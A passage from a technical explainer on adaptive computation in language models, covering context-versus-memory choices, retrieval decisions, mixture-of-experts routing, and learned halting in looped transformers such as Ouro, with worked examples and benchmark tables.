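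The researchers also trained language models based on a standard design with 3 billion parameters. The grown model was worse than the standard one at predicting the first tokens of a text, but better at predicting later tokens and better on average. It scored about 7 percentage points higher on school math problems when given eight worked examples, and needed about 26% less computation to train. This comes close to shifting the frontier, but doesn't fully do so because the early predictions were worse.

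It is uncertain whether in-context learning fades in large language models. The 2023 study didn't test them, but it suggested that ordinary text may delay this fading because it contains many words that vary widely in frequency.

### Does a finished model choose for each input?

In the experiments so far, training mostly pushed a network toward one strategy. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that a trained model can keep both and use whichever suits the input, depending on the examples it sees in training. They trained four existing language models further on translation, database queries and similar tasks, using prompts that contained worked examples chosen in three ways.

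| Examples in the training prompts | Result when a test prompt includes a close match | Result when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gains little from the match | Good |
| Most similar to the question | Good | Often weaker |
| A mixture, with some prompts combining one similar example and several random ones | Among the best | Competitive |

Training only on random examples doesn't reward a model for using them. Training only on similar examples does, but it gives the model little chance to learn when to ignore them, so the model tends to copy too readily. A mixture includes cases where using the examples is right and cases where ignoring them is, so the model can learn to tell these cases apart. Training on the mixture came close to the better of the other two methods across the whole range, as a good selector should.

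Models also have to choose between the text they are given and what they learned in training when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models in cases where they could draw on both the text and the stored fact. Models followed the contradicting text less often when the fact was better known. One Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time when its stored knowledge was least certain, but only 53.8% when it was most certain. This adjustment is sensible because a model's memory is probably more reliable for well-known facts.

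Other influences are less sensible. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) gives an example where a model's answer depends on how authoritative the contradicting text sounds. A model's stored beliefs can also affect whether it relies on them or on the evidence it is given. In a test of six models with evidence in several languages, *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) found that a correct stored belief helped a model pick the right source, while a wrong one could lead it to reject correct evidence.

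Researchers haven't found a simple mechanism that explains when a model relies on context and when it relies on memory. Earlier work identified a single direction in a model's internal activity that researchers can adjust to push its answers toward one or the other, but left open whether the model uses that direction on its own. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes evidence that parts of a network that favor context can start favoring memory when the conflict between the two changes slightly. Memory and context can also work together. In the setting of *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026), a network stores general statistics in its weights and uses the context to decide how much each earlier token should count.

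These choices are best described as learned responses to the input. The model runs the same layers whether it relies on context or memory, so it doesn't select which computations to perform. This distinction may not matter much for Kaura's argument, because a model that relies on the right source for each input still adjusts the tradeoff case by case, without extra computation for a separate decision.

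### Deciding when to look something up

Looking something up is different because it adds a step that the model could skip, so the value of computation applies to it. If searching would raise a model's accuracy to 97%, searching adds only 2 percentage points on questions the model gets right from memory 95% of the time, but 57 points on questions it gets right 40% of the time.

*AdaSearch* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a model to balance stored knowledge against search. The model first reasons about whether its stored knowledge is enough to answer the question, then outputs yes or no. This counts as learned metareasoning because the model learns when a search is needed.

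MARTA, a system described in *Look Before You Leap* (2026), instead measures the model's uncertainty directly. It uses the *entropy* of the model's answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many possibilities, and the *margin* in probability between the two most likely answers. When the model was asked for the capital of France, the entropy was 0.12 and the margin was 0.95, so MARTA let it answer from memory, while a baseline system ran a needless search. On another question, the model spread its probability over many wrong dates, and the entropy was 0.84 and the margin 0.15.

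Both methods depend on the model being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. A model that is confidently wrong has low entropy and a wide margin, so such a check would let it answer from memory in the cases where a search would help most.

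## Does a mixture of experts pick the right experts when the choice matters?

In a *mixture of experts*, a learned router selects a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts, to run for each token in nearly every layer. This is also learned metareasoning, but it happens far more often than the decision to run a search, which a model makes at most a few times per question. In the models tested so far, the choice of experts makes almost no difference on most tokens. On the least certain tokens, other experts in the same model would often have done much better, but it's unclear how much of that improvement a router could have predicted. The best-established benefit of these models comes from their extra parameters and doesn't require especially good routing.

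### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Each layer of an ordinary ("dense") transformer has an attention step, which gathers information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. Every token uses all of the feed-forward network's parameters, so a larger network means more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router. The router learns together with the rest of the model, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains. It handles each token in four steps:

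1. The router multiplies the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) by a table of weights, which gives one score for each expert.
2. It selects the *k* experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, where *x* is the token's vector, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *s*ᵢ is its score:

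output = sum over selected experts of *g*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over selected experts)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and *k* is 2. The first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If their outputs were the single numbers 10 and 4, the layer's output would be 8.4. The model never computes the other two experts' outputs.

The table gives the sizes of some real models, from *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, a survey by Pan, Li and colleagues (2026). A shared expert runs for every token.

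| Model | Experts per layer | Experts run per token | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 30 billion | 3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 + 1 shared | 8 + 1 shared | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 384 + 1 shared | 8 + 1 shared | 1 trillion | 32 billion |

In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts to choose from.

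Without further measures, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training, so they improve and the router selects them even more. Developers usually prevent this with a load-balancing penalty:

penalty = *λ* × *N* × (sum over all experts of *f*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ)

The penalty for uneven expert use is *λN* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, where *N* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the share of assignments that go to expert *i*, *p*ᵢ is the average probability the router gives it, and *λ* sets the penalty's strength. With four equally used experts, the penalty is *λ* × 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼), or *λ*. If every token went to one expert with certainty, it would be 4*λ*. Some developers instead adjust a small bonus on each expert's score until usage evens out. With either method, a token may not go to the best expert for it because that expert is already heavily used.

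### More parameters for the same computation

A mixture of experts could have two advantages over a dense model: it holds more parameters for the same computation per token, and it can choose the experts that suit each token. The first advantage doesn't depend much on the second. If a router assigned each kind of token to an arbitrary but fixed set of experts, those experts would still learn to handle that kind of token, and the model could store more than a dense model that uses equal computation. A mixture's good results therefore don't prove that its router chooses well.

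The advantage from extra parameters is well supported. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026), in *Slicing and Dicing*, trained over 2,000 models with up to 6.6 billion parameters. With computation per token held constant, adding or enlarging experts kept improving predictions, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as each token used. Splitting a dense network into small pieces that all ran for every token made it worse, so the gain came from the additional parameters. Load-balancing settings mattered little within a reasonable range. The smallest mixtures, with 10 or 20 million parameters used per token, did no better than dense models unless they had much more training data.

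A mixture of experts achieves higher quality than a dense model for the same amount of computation, but it requires more memory. *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out that all the experts have to stay in memory even though only a few run for each token. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B needs about 60 gigabytes, while a dense model with the same computation per token would need about 6.

### Do extra experts help reasoning as much as memory?

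In 2024, the extra parameters in a mixture of experts seemed useful mainly for remembering facts. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) proved two results about one-layer networks. The first is that if the layer's vectors are too short, no number of experts lets it decide whether a path of exactly two steps connects two points in a graph, while a dense network with somewhat longer vectors can. The second concerns memorizing arbitrary labels for *n* random sequences. A dense network needs on the order of *n* parameters, but a mixture can do it using only about √(*nm*) of its parameters at a time, where *m* is the length of its vectors. With a million sequences and vectors of 100 numbers, that is roughly 10,000 parameters rather than a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

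Experiments matched the theory. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to memorize phone books of made-up names and numbers, the amount a model could memorize depended on its total parameters. A mixture that used 42 million parameters per token memorized more than a dense model ten times that size. Extra experts helped little with finding the shortest path through a 50-point graph, where accuracy depended mostly on the number of parameters used per token. In language models trained on ordinary text, extra experts similarly helped more with questions about facts than with questions that required math or common sense.

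These comparisons mostly match models by total parameters, which is the right basis if memory is scarce. They leave out the mixture's advantage when computation is scarce. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), a mixture with 27 billion parameters beat a dense model with 4 billion on every benchmark, including reasoning, after both were trained with the same amount of computation.

Even with equal computation, a model can have too many experts for reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models with 8 to 256 experts per layer on the same 125 billion tokens. Models with more experts were better at predicting text and answering trivia questions, but accuracy on school math problems rose and then fell. It peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters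 for this amount of text. Accuracy on coding problems followed a similar pattern in the models that used more computation per token.

A likely reason is that with more experts, each one trains on fewer examples. Those may be enough to store a fact but not to learn a method. Further training by trial and error improved the models' math but didn't remove the decline. Taking the most common of 128 answers didn't remove it either. Running more experts per token helped with reasoning, even when the number of training tokens per parameter stayed the same. Nakamura and colleagues note that with more data, the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher.

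Later results suggest that the conflict between memory and reasoning is weaker than it looked in 2024. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), adding experts improved reasoning scores at all three model sizes tested. With equal training computation, mixtures that used 0.3 billion parameters per token beat a dense model with 1 billion. *Conditional Memory* replaces some of a model's experts with a table for looking up stored information. This raised scores by 5.0 points on one set of reasoning problems and by only 3.0 on a broad test of knowledge, so better storage can help reasoning too. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among released reasoning models, mixtures had the best accuracy for a given amount of computation on several hard math and science tests. Mixtures use less computation per token, so they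 can write longer reasoning with the same total computation. But the released models differ in their training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts.

### Comparing the chosen experts with the alternatives

Testing the router itself requires keeping the model fixed and changing only which experts the router picks. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They had the model solve difficult competition math problems and kept one correct solution for each of 100 problems. For every token in a solution, they took the 32 experts with the highest scores in the model's last layer, added random noise to the scores, and selected the new top eight. They repeated this 32 times to get 32 alternative sets of experts, or *routes*, each using the same amount of computation as the standard route.

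They then ran the model with each route and recorded the probability it gave to the next token in the correct solution. They called a token "confident" if this probability averaged over 90% across the alternative routes, "ambiguous" if between 50% and 90%, and "fragile" if 50% or less.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard route was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
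| Standard route was among the best ten | 80.5% | 26.5% | 36.7% |
| Probability of the correct token, standard route | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability of the correct token, best route | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

On confident tokens, the router often found the best route, but any route would have done almost equally well. On fragile tokens, the best route would have raised the probability of the correct token by 20.4 percentage points, but the router almost never chose that route. Earlier research suggests that a few uncertain tokens often determine whether a solution succeeds, so these failures could matter more than their 6.9% share implies.

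The gap on fragile tokens was smaller in earlier layers, at 11.4 points in the first layer and 12.8 in a middle one. The gap was about 20 points on two other math competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. In three other models, it ranged from 11.8 points in GPT-OSS-20B to 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These gaps overstate how badly the router chooses, because Yoon and colleagues picked the best of 33 routes after seeing how each one performed. If the routes' probabilities for a token were scattered randomly around 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 33 would average about 61%, almost exactly the measured figure. That would be true even if the token's vector contained no information about which route would be best. Comparisons with the best choice in hindsight have the same problem for routers that choose among whole language models.

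The rankings also suggest that the router's choices on fragile tokens were mediocre rather than bad. A route picked at random from the 33 would be the best 3% of the time and among the best ten 30% of the time. The standard route was the best less often than a random pick would be, but among the best ten slightly more often. In OLMoE, another of the models, the standard route was the best on 6.4% of fragile tokens and among the best ten on 59%, so that router did better than chance.

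The test also counts only the next token in one correct solution as right. A fragile token may be one of several good ways to continue, and a route that makes it more likely could make an equally good alternative less likely. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the token may have been a lucky choice, which would make the room for improvement look larger than it is.

### Why training doesn't correct these choices

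Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to what training measures. A language model learns by reducing its *loss*, which is high when it gives the correct next token a low probability. The loss depends only on the experts that ran. If a selected expert's output would have lowered the loss, training raises its score, and if it would have raised the loss, training lowers its score. An expert that wasn't selected gets no such correction:

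effect of expert *i*'s score on the loss = *g*ᵢ × (effect on the loss of moving the layer's output toward *E*ᵢ(*x*)) if selected, or 0 if not

The load-balancing penalty can bring neglected experts into use, but it measures only how often the router uses each expert, not whether a different expert would have predicted the token better. The router uses only the experts it scores highest for each token, so it still gets no information about how well the others would have done.

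Yoon and colleagues tested whether the missing information would help by retraining only the router in the last layer. They used about 2,200 correct solutions each for Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Whenever the model gave the next token a probability below about 90%, they sampled alternative routes. If the best alternative beat the current route, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of those found only in the current one. The retraining changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters.

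They tested the result on 90 competition problems, with 160 answers to each, and measured how often at least one of *K* answers was correct. The retrained models did slightly better than the originals for most values of *K*. They treat this as evidence that better routing is possible, not as a practical improvement. Their error margins account for randomness in the answers but not in the choice of problems, which makes the small gains less certain.

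Retraining the router also did not narrow the gap between the best route and the chosen one. When the researchers repeated their analysis, the share of fragile tokens had fallen from 9.8% to 8.2%, and the router picked the best route for 2.4% of them, up from 0.6%. But the best route still beat the chosen one by 20.5 points on fragile tokens, compared with 19.2 before. Either most of the gap exists because the best route is identified in hindsight, or closing it takes more than retraining one simple router on a few thousand solutions.

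The router can also learn by trying other experts during training. *ProbMoE* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) selects experts at random in training, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, and adjusts each expert's chance of selection according to the results. The table shows scores for two models after further training on specific tasks. In the "frozen" version, the experts learned but the router did not change.

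| Task | OLMoE: frozen | OLMoE: standard | OLMoE: ProbMoE | Qwen1.5: frozen | Qwen1.5: standard | Qwen1.5: ProbMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 44.9 | 45.9 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Law | 22.5 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 34.4 |
| Translation | 28.3 | 27.6 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 30.0 | 39.2 |
| Code | 17.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 35.2 | 32.8 | 35.0 |
| Summaries | 36.1 | 33.7 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 39.0 | 44.4 |

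In six of the ten comparisons, the frozen router scored higher than the router trained the standard way, as one would expect if standard training gives the router little information about the alternatives. ProbMoE clearly beat standard training in eight of the ten, and roughly tied or lost slightly in the other two. Random selection alone was not enough, since it scored only 46.6 on school math with OLMoE when combined with a different way of adjusting the router.

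### Varying the number of experts

A standard router decides which experts to run but not how many, so every token gets the same amount of computation. Researchers have tried several ways to make the number vary:

- *Expert choice* assigns each expert the tokens that score highest for it, so a token may get many experts or none. The method has to compare all the tokens at once, which is impossible when a model writes one token at a time.
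- *Expert threshold* runs an expert whenever its score for a token exceeds a set level. The system adjusts each level so that every expert handles its planned share of tokens on average.
- *Zero-computation experts* return their input unchanged. A router that selects some of them runs fewer real experts.
- ProbMoE's "dynamic" version lets the router choose any number of experts within a range.

Varying the number of experts used per token can improve a model without increasing its average computation. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a model with 2.4 billion parameters, standard routing needed 1.6 times as many training tokens as the threshold method to reach the same quality. LongCat-Flash, a released model with 560 billion parameters, has zero-computation experts and uses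 between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, averaging 27 billion. In a smaller trial reported in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), a model with zero-computation experts predicted text better than one that always ran eight experts, with the same average computation.

*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes models that ran two real experts per token on average. Giving them more zero-computation options to choose from kept reducing the training loss, but test scores were highest when about half of the selected experts were real.

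The evidence from ProbMoE is weaker. Its dynamic version used 75% to 85% as many experts as the fixed version, and its scores changed by between −1.8 and +0.4 points on OLMoE and between −4.3 and +3.2 on Qwen1.5. On Qwen1.5, it used exactly 75% as many experts on all three tasks, as would a router that always ran three experts instead of four. ProbMoE doesn't include a version trained with a fixed, smaller number of experts, so we can't tell how much the flexibility contributed.

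### Do hard tokens get more experts?

If these routers spent computation where it was most useful, one might expect difficult tokens to get more experts. The patterns researchers report don't agree.

| System | More experts | Fewer experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProbMoE, dynamic version | Rare tokens, punctuation, word fragments; legal text | Common tokens, numerals; school math |
| LD-MoLE | Rare tokens | Common tokens |
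| LongCat-Flash | English text | Chinese and math; in the first layer, numbers, punctuation and words like "the" |
| Expert threshold | Punctuation, ends of sentences, numerical results | Common content words |

Rare tokens got more experts in both ProbMoE and *LD-MoLE* (2025), which adds small trainable experts to an existing model. But rarity isn't the same as difficulty. School math requires more reasoning than most text, yet it got the fewest experts in ProbMoE, and the dynamic version lost the most accuracy on it.

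Sun and colleagues grouped tokens by difficulty, measured by how badly the model predicted them. With the threshold method, tokens of medium difficulty got the most experts, and the hardest got fewer. A version of expert choice that compared only about 2,000 tokens at a time did give harder tokens more experts, but it predicted text worse than both the threshold method and standard routing. Part of its disadvantage arose because it assigned experts differently in training and testing, so this result doesn't prove that favoring hard tokens is a mistake.

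Still, extra computation doesn't help with every hard token. If a token is hard to predict because it is a stranger's name, using more experts won't make it predictable.

Experiments with *diffusion language models* illustrate this. These models start with every word of a text hidden and fill in the words over many steps, often several at once. Because they process the whole text at every step, they can use expert choice. In *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) varied the average number of experts per token from 8 to 32 depending on how much of the text was still hidden. They compared six schedules with a constant 20 experts, keeping the average computation equal. The table gives four of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

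| Schedule | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Steady increase as fewer words remain hidden | 36.5 |
| Constant | 37.1 |
| Most experts when about half the words are hidden | 37.3 |
| Steady decrease as fewer words remain hidden | 37.5 |

Extra experts helped most near the end, when the model had plenty of context for the few remaining words, and helped little at the start, when it had the least context. The best schedule also beat a constant number of experts at every checkpoint in a larger 8-billion-parameter model, though the researchers trained each version only once. The details of the schedule matter, because only one of the six schedules beat the constant number in the smaller model, and another that also favored the later steps did slightly worse.

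In these models, the router learns which tokens each expert processes, but people set how much computation each step gets. The schedule depends only on the share of tokens that are hidden, so a nursery rhyme and a legal contract get the same number of experts at the same stage.

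## Can a network learn how many steps an input needs?

In the diffusion language models above, people decide how much computation each step gets. A network can instead learn how many steps to take on an input before it produces any output. Such networks take more steps on harder puzzles, but the evidence from ordinary text is weaker. On text, learned stopping rules use less computation than always running the network at full depth, but they often do little better than a simple confidence rule or a well-chosen fixed depth.

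### Learning when to stop

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a network that can process the same input repeatedly. After each step, an extra unit outputs a halting probability between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these probabilities add up to at least 0.99. The network's final output is a weighted average of the outputs from all the steps. Each step's weight is its halting probability, except that the last step gets whatever weight brings the total to 1.

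| Step | Halting probability | Running total | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 9 |

Here the network stops after the third step, because the running total has passed 0.99. The final output is 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9, or 6.5.

Without a penalty, the network would tend to compute for as long as it could. Graves therefore added one to the training loss:

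loss = prediction error + *τ* × (number of steps + weight of the last step)

The bracket is 3.3 in the example, and *τ* sets how much it counts. Training works by small adjustments, which usually leave the number of steps unchanged but can gradually reduce the weight of the last step. If the second halting probability rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the bracket would fall to 3.2. At 0.79, the network would stop after two steps, and the bracket would jump from about 3.01 to 2.8. Graves's method ignores such jumps when it calculates the adjustments.

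In one test, the network received 64 numbers and had to report whether the count of ones was odd. Without adaptive computation it was wrong almost 40% of the time, not much better than guessing. With a *τ* of 0.03 or less, its average error was below 5%. But the network without adaptive computation took only one step, and Graves didn't test one that always took, say, ten. The gain therefore shows that extra steps help, but it doesn't show that the network benefits from choosing how many to take. On a sorting task, the best networks cut the error from about 12% to 6%, using roughly nine times the computation.

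The penalty was hard to set because prediction error and computing time have no common unit. In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) found that Graves's method solved their version of the odd-or-even task for only a few values of *τ*, and even then the results varied widely with the random seed. They changed the training signal in two ways.

In PonderNet, each halting value is the chance of stopping at that step if the network hasn't already stopped. With values of 0.2 and 0.5 and a limit of three steps, it stops after the first step 20% of the time, after the second 40% of the time (half of the remaining 80%), and after the third 40% of the time. Training averages the errors of the three answers, weighted by these chances, so each step has to produce a good answer on its own. Graves instead averaged the answers and measured the error of that average.

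Second, PonderNet replaces the penalty on steps with a penalty for straying from a target distribution of stopping times. The target is easier to choose because it corresponds to an average number of steps. The choice also matters less, since a network with a target of about ten steps ended up using roughly three. The network failed only when the target was about one step.

### Three later designs

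The simplest later design stops as soon as the prediction looks confident, for example when the most likely answer is far ahead of the second. *Looped World Models* (2026) traces this kind of early exit back to 2017. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, tested it on a small network that solves arithmetic problems by repeating the same four layers up to six times. The network needed 3.5 loops at a fixed depth to get 98% of the answers right, but an average of 1.5 with a confidence rule. People write this rule and tune its threshold, so it is only partly learned metareasoning.

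A second design lets some tokens skip layers. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter et al., 2024), a router scores every token before a layer. The highest-scoring tokens go through the layer, and the rest skip it unchanged. In the best version, every other layer processed only an eighth of the tokens. Because attention compares tokens in pairs, those layers made a sixty-fourth of the usual comparisons.

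With equal training computation, letting tokens skip layers improved the training objective by up to 1.5% over a standard network. Other versions matched the standard network with about half the computation per pass. Networks that chose tokens at random did much worse, which is good evidence that the router had learned which tokens needed the layer.

*MoDDiT* (Liesen, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) applied layer skipping to image generation. Its model beat a standard one on most measures of image quality with about the same computation. Some layers still process every token. When the other layers processed only a quarter of the tokens, the model beat the standard one on three measures with 22% less computation.

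The third design repeats the same layers a variable number of times. Looping adds computation without adding parameters, the reverse of a mixture of experts. *Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained a router to set the number of loops for each token. With equal training computation, its models predicted text better than standard networks with more parameters. Part of this gain may come from extra data, since a model that uses less computation per token can train on more text.

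*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, a family of looped language models that run all of their layers up to four times. After each loop, an exit gate gives the chance of stopping there, as in PonderNet. The model stops processing a token once the total chance of having stopped passes a threshold set by the user. If the chance is 20% after the first loop and 40% after the second, the total is 52%, so with a threshold of 50% the model stops after two loops.

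Without correction, such a gate tends toward always using the last loop. Later loops predict better, so the gate gives them more probability, and they then get more training and improve further. Zhu and colleagues countered this by rewarding the gate for spreading its probability over all four loops. They then froze the rest of the model and trained the gate on how much each extra loop had reduced the prediction error, with a reduction of 0.005 as the threshold for continuing. This is the one-step rule from rational metareasoning, except that the researchers chose the threshold themselves. Like that rule, it can undervalue a loop that helps only when another one follows.

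Looping helps more with reasoning than with memory. Zhu and colleagues compared a 12-layer network with a 3-layer network run four times, which takes the same amount of computation. On arithmetic problems with 24 operations, the looped network got 92.2% right and the standard one 34.8%. But a network stores about two bits of facts per parameter whether it loops or not, so the 12-layer network can store far more because it has more parameters.

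On standard tests, Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model roughly matches an ordinary model with 4 billion. But four loops take about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with more than 5 billion parameters, so looping saves memory but not computation.

### Does a learned exit beat a fixed depth?

Zhu and colleagues report that the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when its gate chose the number of loops and used 2.5 on average. The model scored 60.4% with a fixed two loops and 66.7% with three, so running a random half of the questions with two loops and the rest with three would score about 63.6%. The gate beat this random mix by over two points. Before its special training, the gate scored about 64%, barely better than the random mix.

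*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (Mishra, Padres and colleagues, 2026) tested the released model more widely, with a change that lets early exits save computation in practice. The table compares its results with random mixes of fixed depths, calculated the same way. The average number of loops covers all the tests together, so each comparison is approximate.

| Type of test | Average loops | Learned exit (%) | Random mix (%) |
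|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 2.63 | 66.2 | 66.0 |
| Multiple choice | 3.21 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Written answers | 2.63 | 58.0 | 51.4 |
| Written answers | 3.21 | 62.4 | 61.3 |

The learned exit gained nothing on multiple-choice tests, but it helped with written answers, especially at low depth. The larger Ouro reasoning model showed the same pattern. It scored 58.5% with an average of 2.30 loops, compared with 48.9% when it always used two. With an average of exactly three loops, it scored 62.0%, compared with 61.8% when it always used three.

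Even the large gains don't prove that the gate picks the right tokens. Processing a few tokens in each answer more deeply might help no matter which tokens they are, and Mishra and colleagues didn't compare the gate with a random choice of the same share of tokens, as Raposo and colleagues had done for layer skipping.

Simple rules also compete well with learned gates. Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with the best of several confidence and stability rules on six tests and two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer loops in seven. It did both in three, and the gate did both in two.

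In Popescu and colleagues' arithmetic networks, learned gates did clearly worse than a confidence rule. A network trained without a gate reached 95% accuracy in an average of 1.4 loops using the confidence rule, while networks trained with gates needed 2.8 or 3.6. During training, the gate also determines how much each loop's errors count, so a poor gate can leave the early loops with poor answers. When the researchers added a new gate to a finished network that had been trained without one, and trained that gate, it worked well. The difficulty therefore seems to come from training the gate and the network together, not from the gate itself.

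### Do harder inputs get more steps?

Networks usually learn how many steps an input needs when the task is a puzzle. Graves's most efficient networks for addition took about one extra step for each extra digit. PonderNet was trained on inputs with up to 48 nonzero numbers. On inputs with 49 to 96, its average rose from about three steps to five, and it got nearly all of them right.

The results on ordinary text are less clear. When Graves's network predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time, extra steps barely improved its accuracy. It used more steps at spaces and punctuation, where a new word or phrase was about to begin, but not at random ID numbers, where extra computation can't help.

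Ouro's gate adapts much less than its design suggests. Mishra and colleagues found that most tokens exited after two or three loops, depending on the threshold, and almost none after one. Most also exited at the same depth as the previous token. The researchers attribute this to the reward for spreading probability across depths, which applies to each token separately. In a model with two possible depths, the reward pushes the gate toward a 50% chance of each depth for both an easy token and a hard one. If the reward applied only to the average across tokens, the gate could send the easy token to the first depth and the hard one to the second, and the average would still be even.

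When Mishra and colleagues trained small models with this correction, the number of loops varied much more from token to token. In the few samples they inspected, commas and spaces exited early, the opposite of what Graves saw. After they also trained the model with early exits in place, it predicted text better when tokens could exit early than when every token ran four loops. These models had only 160 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether larger ones would benefit.

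Each layer in Mixture-of-Depths processes a fixed number of tokens, so the model can divide computation differently within a passage but cannot give a hard passage more than an easy one of the same length. Liesen and colleagues relaxed this limit for part of each layer. Their models used more computation on detailed images than on plain ones, and more on the moving parts of videos.

### Do extra steps beyond training help?

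More loops can make the answer worse. Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro with up to four loops because training with eight had been unstable, then tested it with up to eight.

| Loops | Smaller base model, MMLU (%) | Larger reasoning model, olympiad problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.3 |

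An extra loop can have negative value, even ignoring the compute it uses, because after four loops the network's internal state is one that never occurred in training. The rule that information can't hurt a decision-maker if it takes no resources to obtain doesn't apply, because a loop rewrites the internal state without adding information. Ouro's responses to harmful requests were an exception and kept getting safer beyond four loops.

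Stopping earlier than in training can fail too. Nanbeige4.2-3B was built for exactly two loops, and its score fell to zero when Mishra and colleagues ran it with only one. A network has to be trained at several depths to work at several depths, but this can wait until late in training. In *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage*, Piterbarg, McLeish and colleagues (2026) varied the depth only in a short final phase. For 1-billion-parameter models, this cut the estimated training computation by 31% to 37% and kept the final loss within 0.8% of the usual method's.

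### Why skipped steps may not save time

Processors run fastest when they handle many tokens in one batch, because they load the network's weights from memory once and use them for every token. Suppose loading the weights takes 10 milliseconds and each token adds 0.05 milliseconds. A loop with 64 tokens takes 13.2 milliseconds. If half the tokens exit, the next loop takes 11.6 milliseconds, so halving the operations cuts the time by only 12%.

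Tokens that leave early also create gaps in the model's memory. At each loop, attention reads the results that earlier tokens stored at that loop, and a token that left after two loops has none for the third. Ouro's original code therefore ran all four loops for every token and ignored the later ones, so leaving early saved nothing. Mishra and colleagues instead let later tokens read each earlier token's last stored result. This saved up to 30% of the computation and memory with about the same accuracy.

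In *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) addressed the shrinking batches by filling the empty places with new tokens between loops. This works because every loop uses the same weights, so a token on its first loop can share a batch with one on its third. Tokens at different depths of an ordinary network can't share a batch because each layer has its own weights. The gate also has to signal each exit one loop ahead, so the system has time to prepare the next batch.

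With this method, Ouro produced text 1.32 to 1.53 times as fast as with four loops for every token. Refilling worked less well for Huginn, a looped model with half of its layers outside the loop, because each new token must first pass through those layers. Huginn did best when the system removed finished tokens and let the batch shrink, which made it 1.30 to 1.37 times as fast as at full depth.

Mixture-of-Depths avoids most of these difficulties by fixing in advance how many tokens each layer processes. But like expert choice, it has to compare each token with later ones that the model hasn't written yet. Raposo and colleagues trained a small predictor to guess which tokens the router would select, and it soon reached 99% accuracy.

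Running a fixed number of loops is still a strong alternative to a learned exit because it needs no special software. Always running three loops instead of four would make the looped part of Ouro about 1.33 times as fast, but lower its average on the written tests from 64.2% to 60.5%. The learned exit averaged 3.21 loops and scored 62.4%, but it could make the looped part at most 1.25 times as fast.

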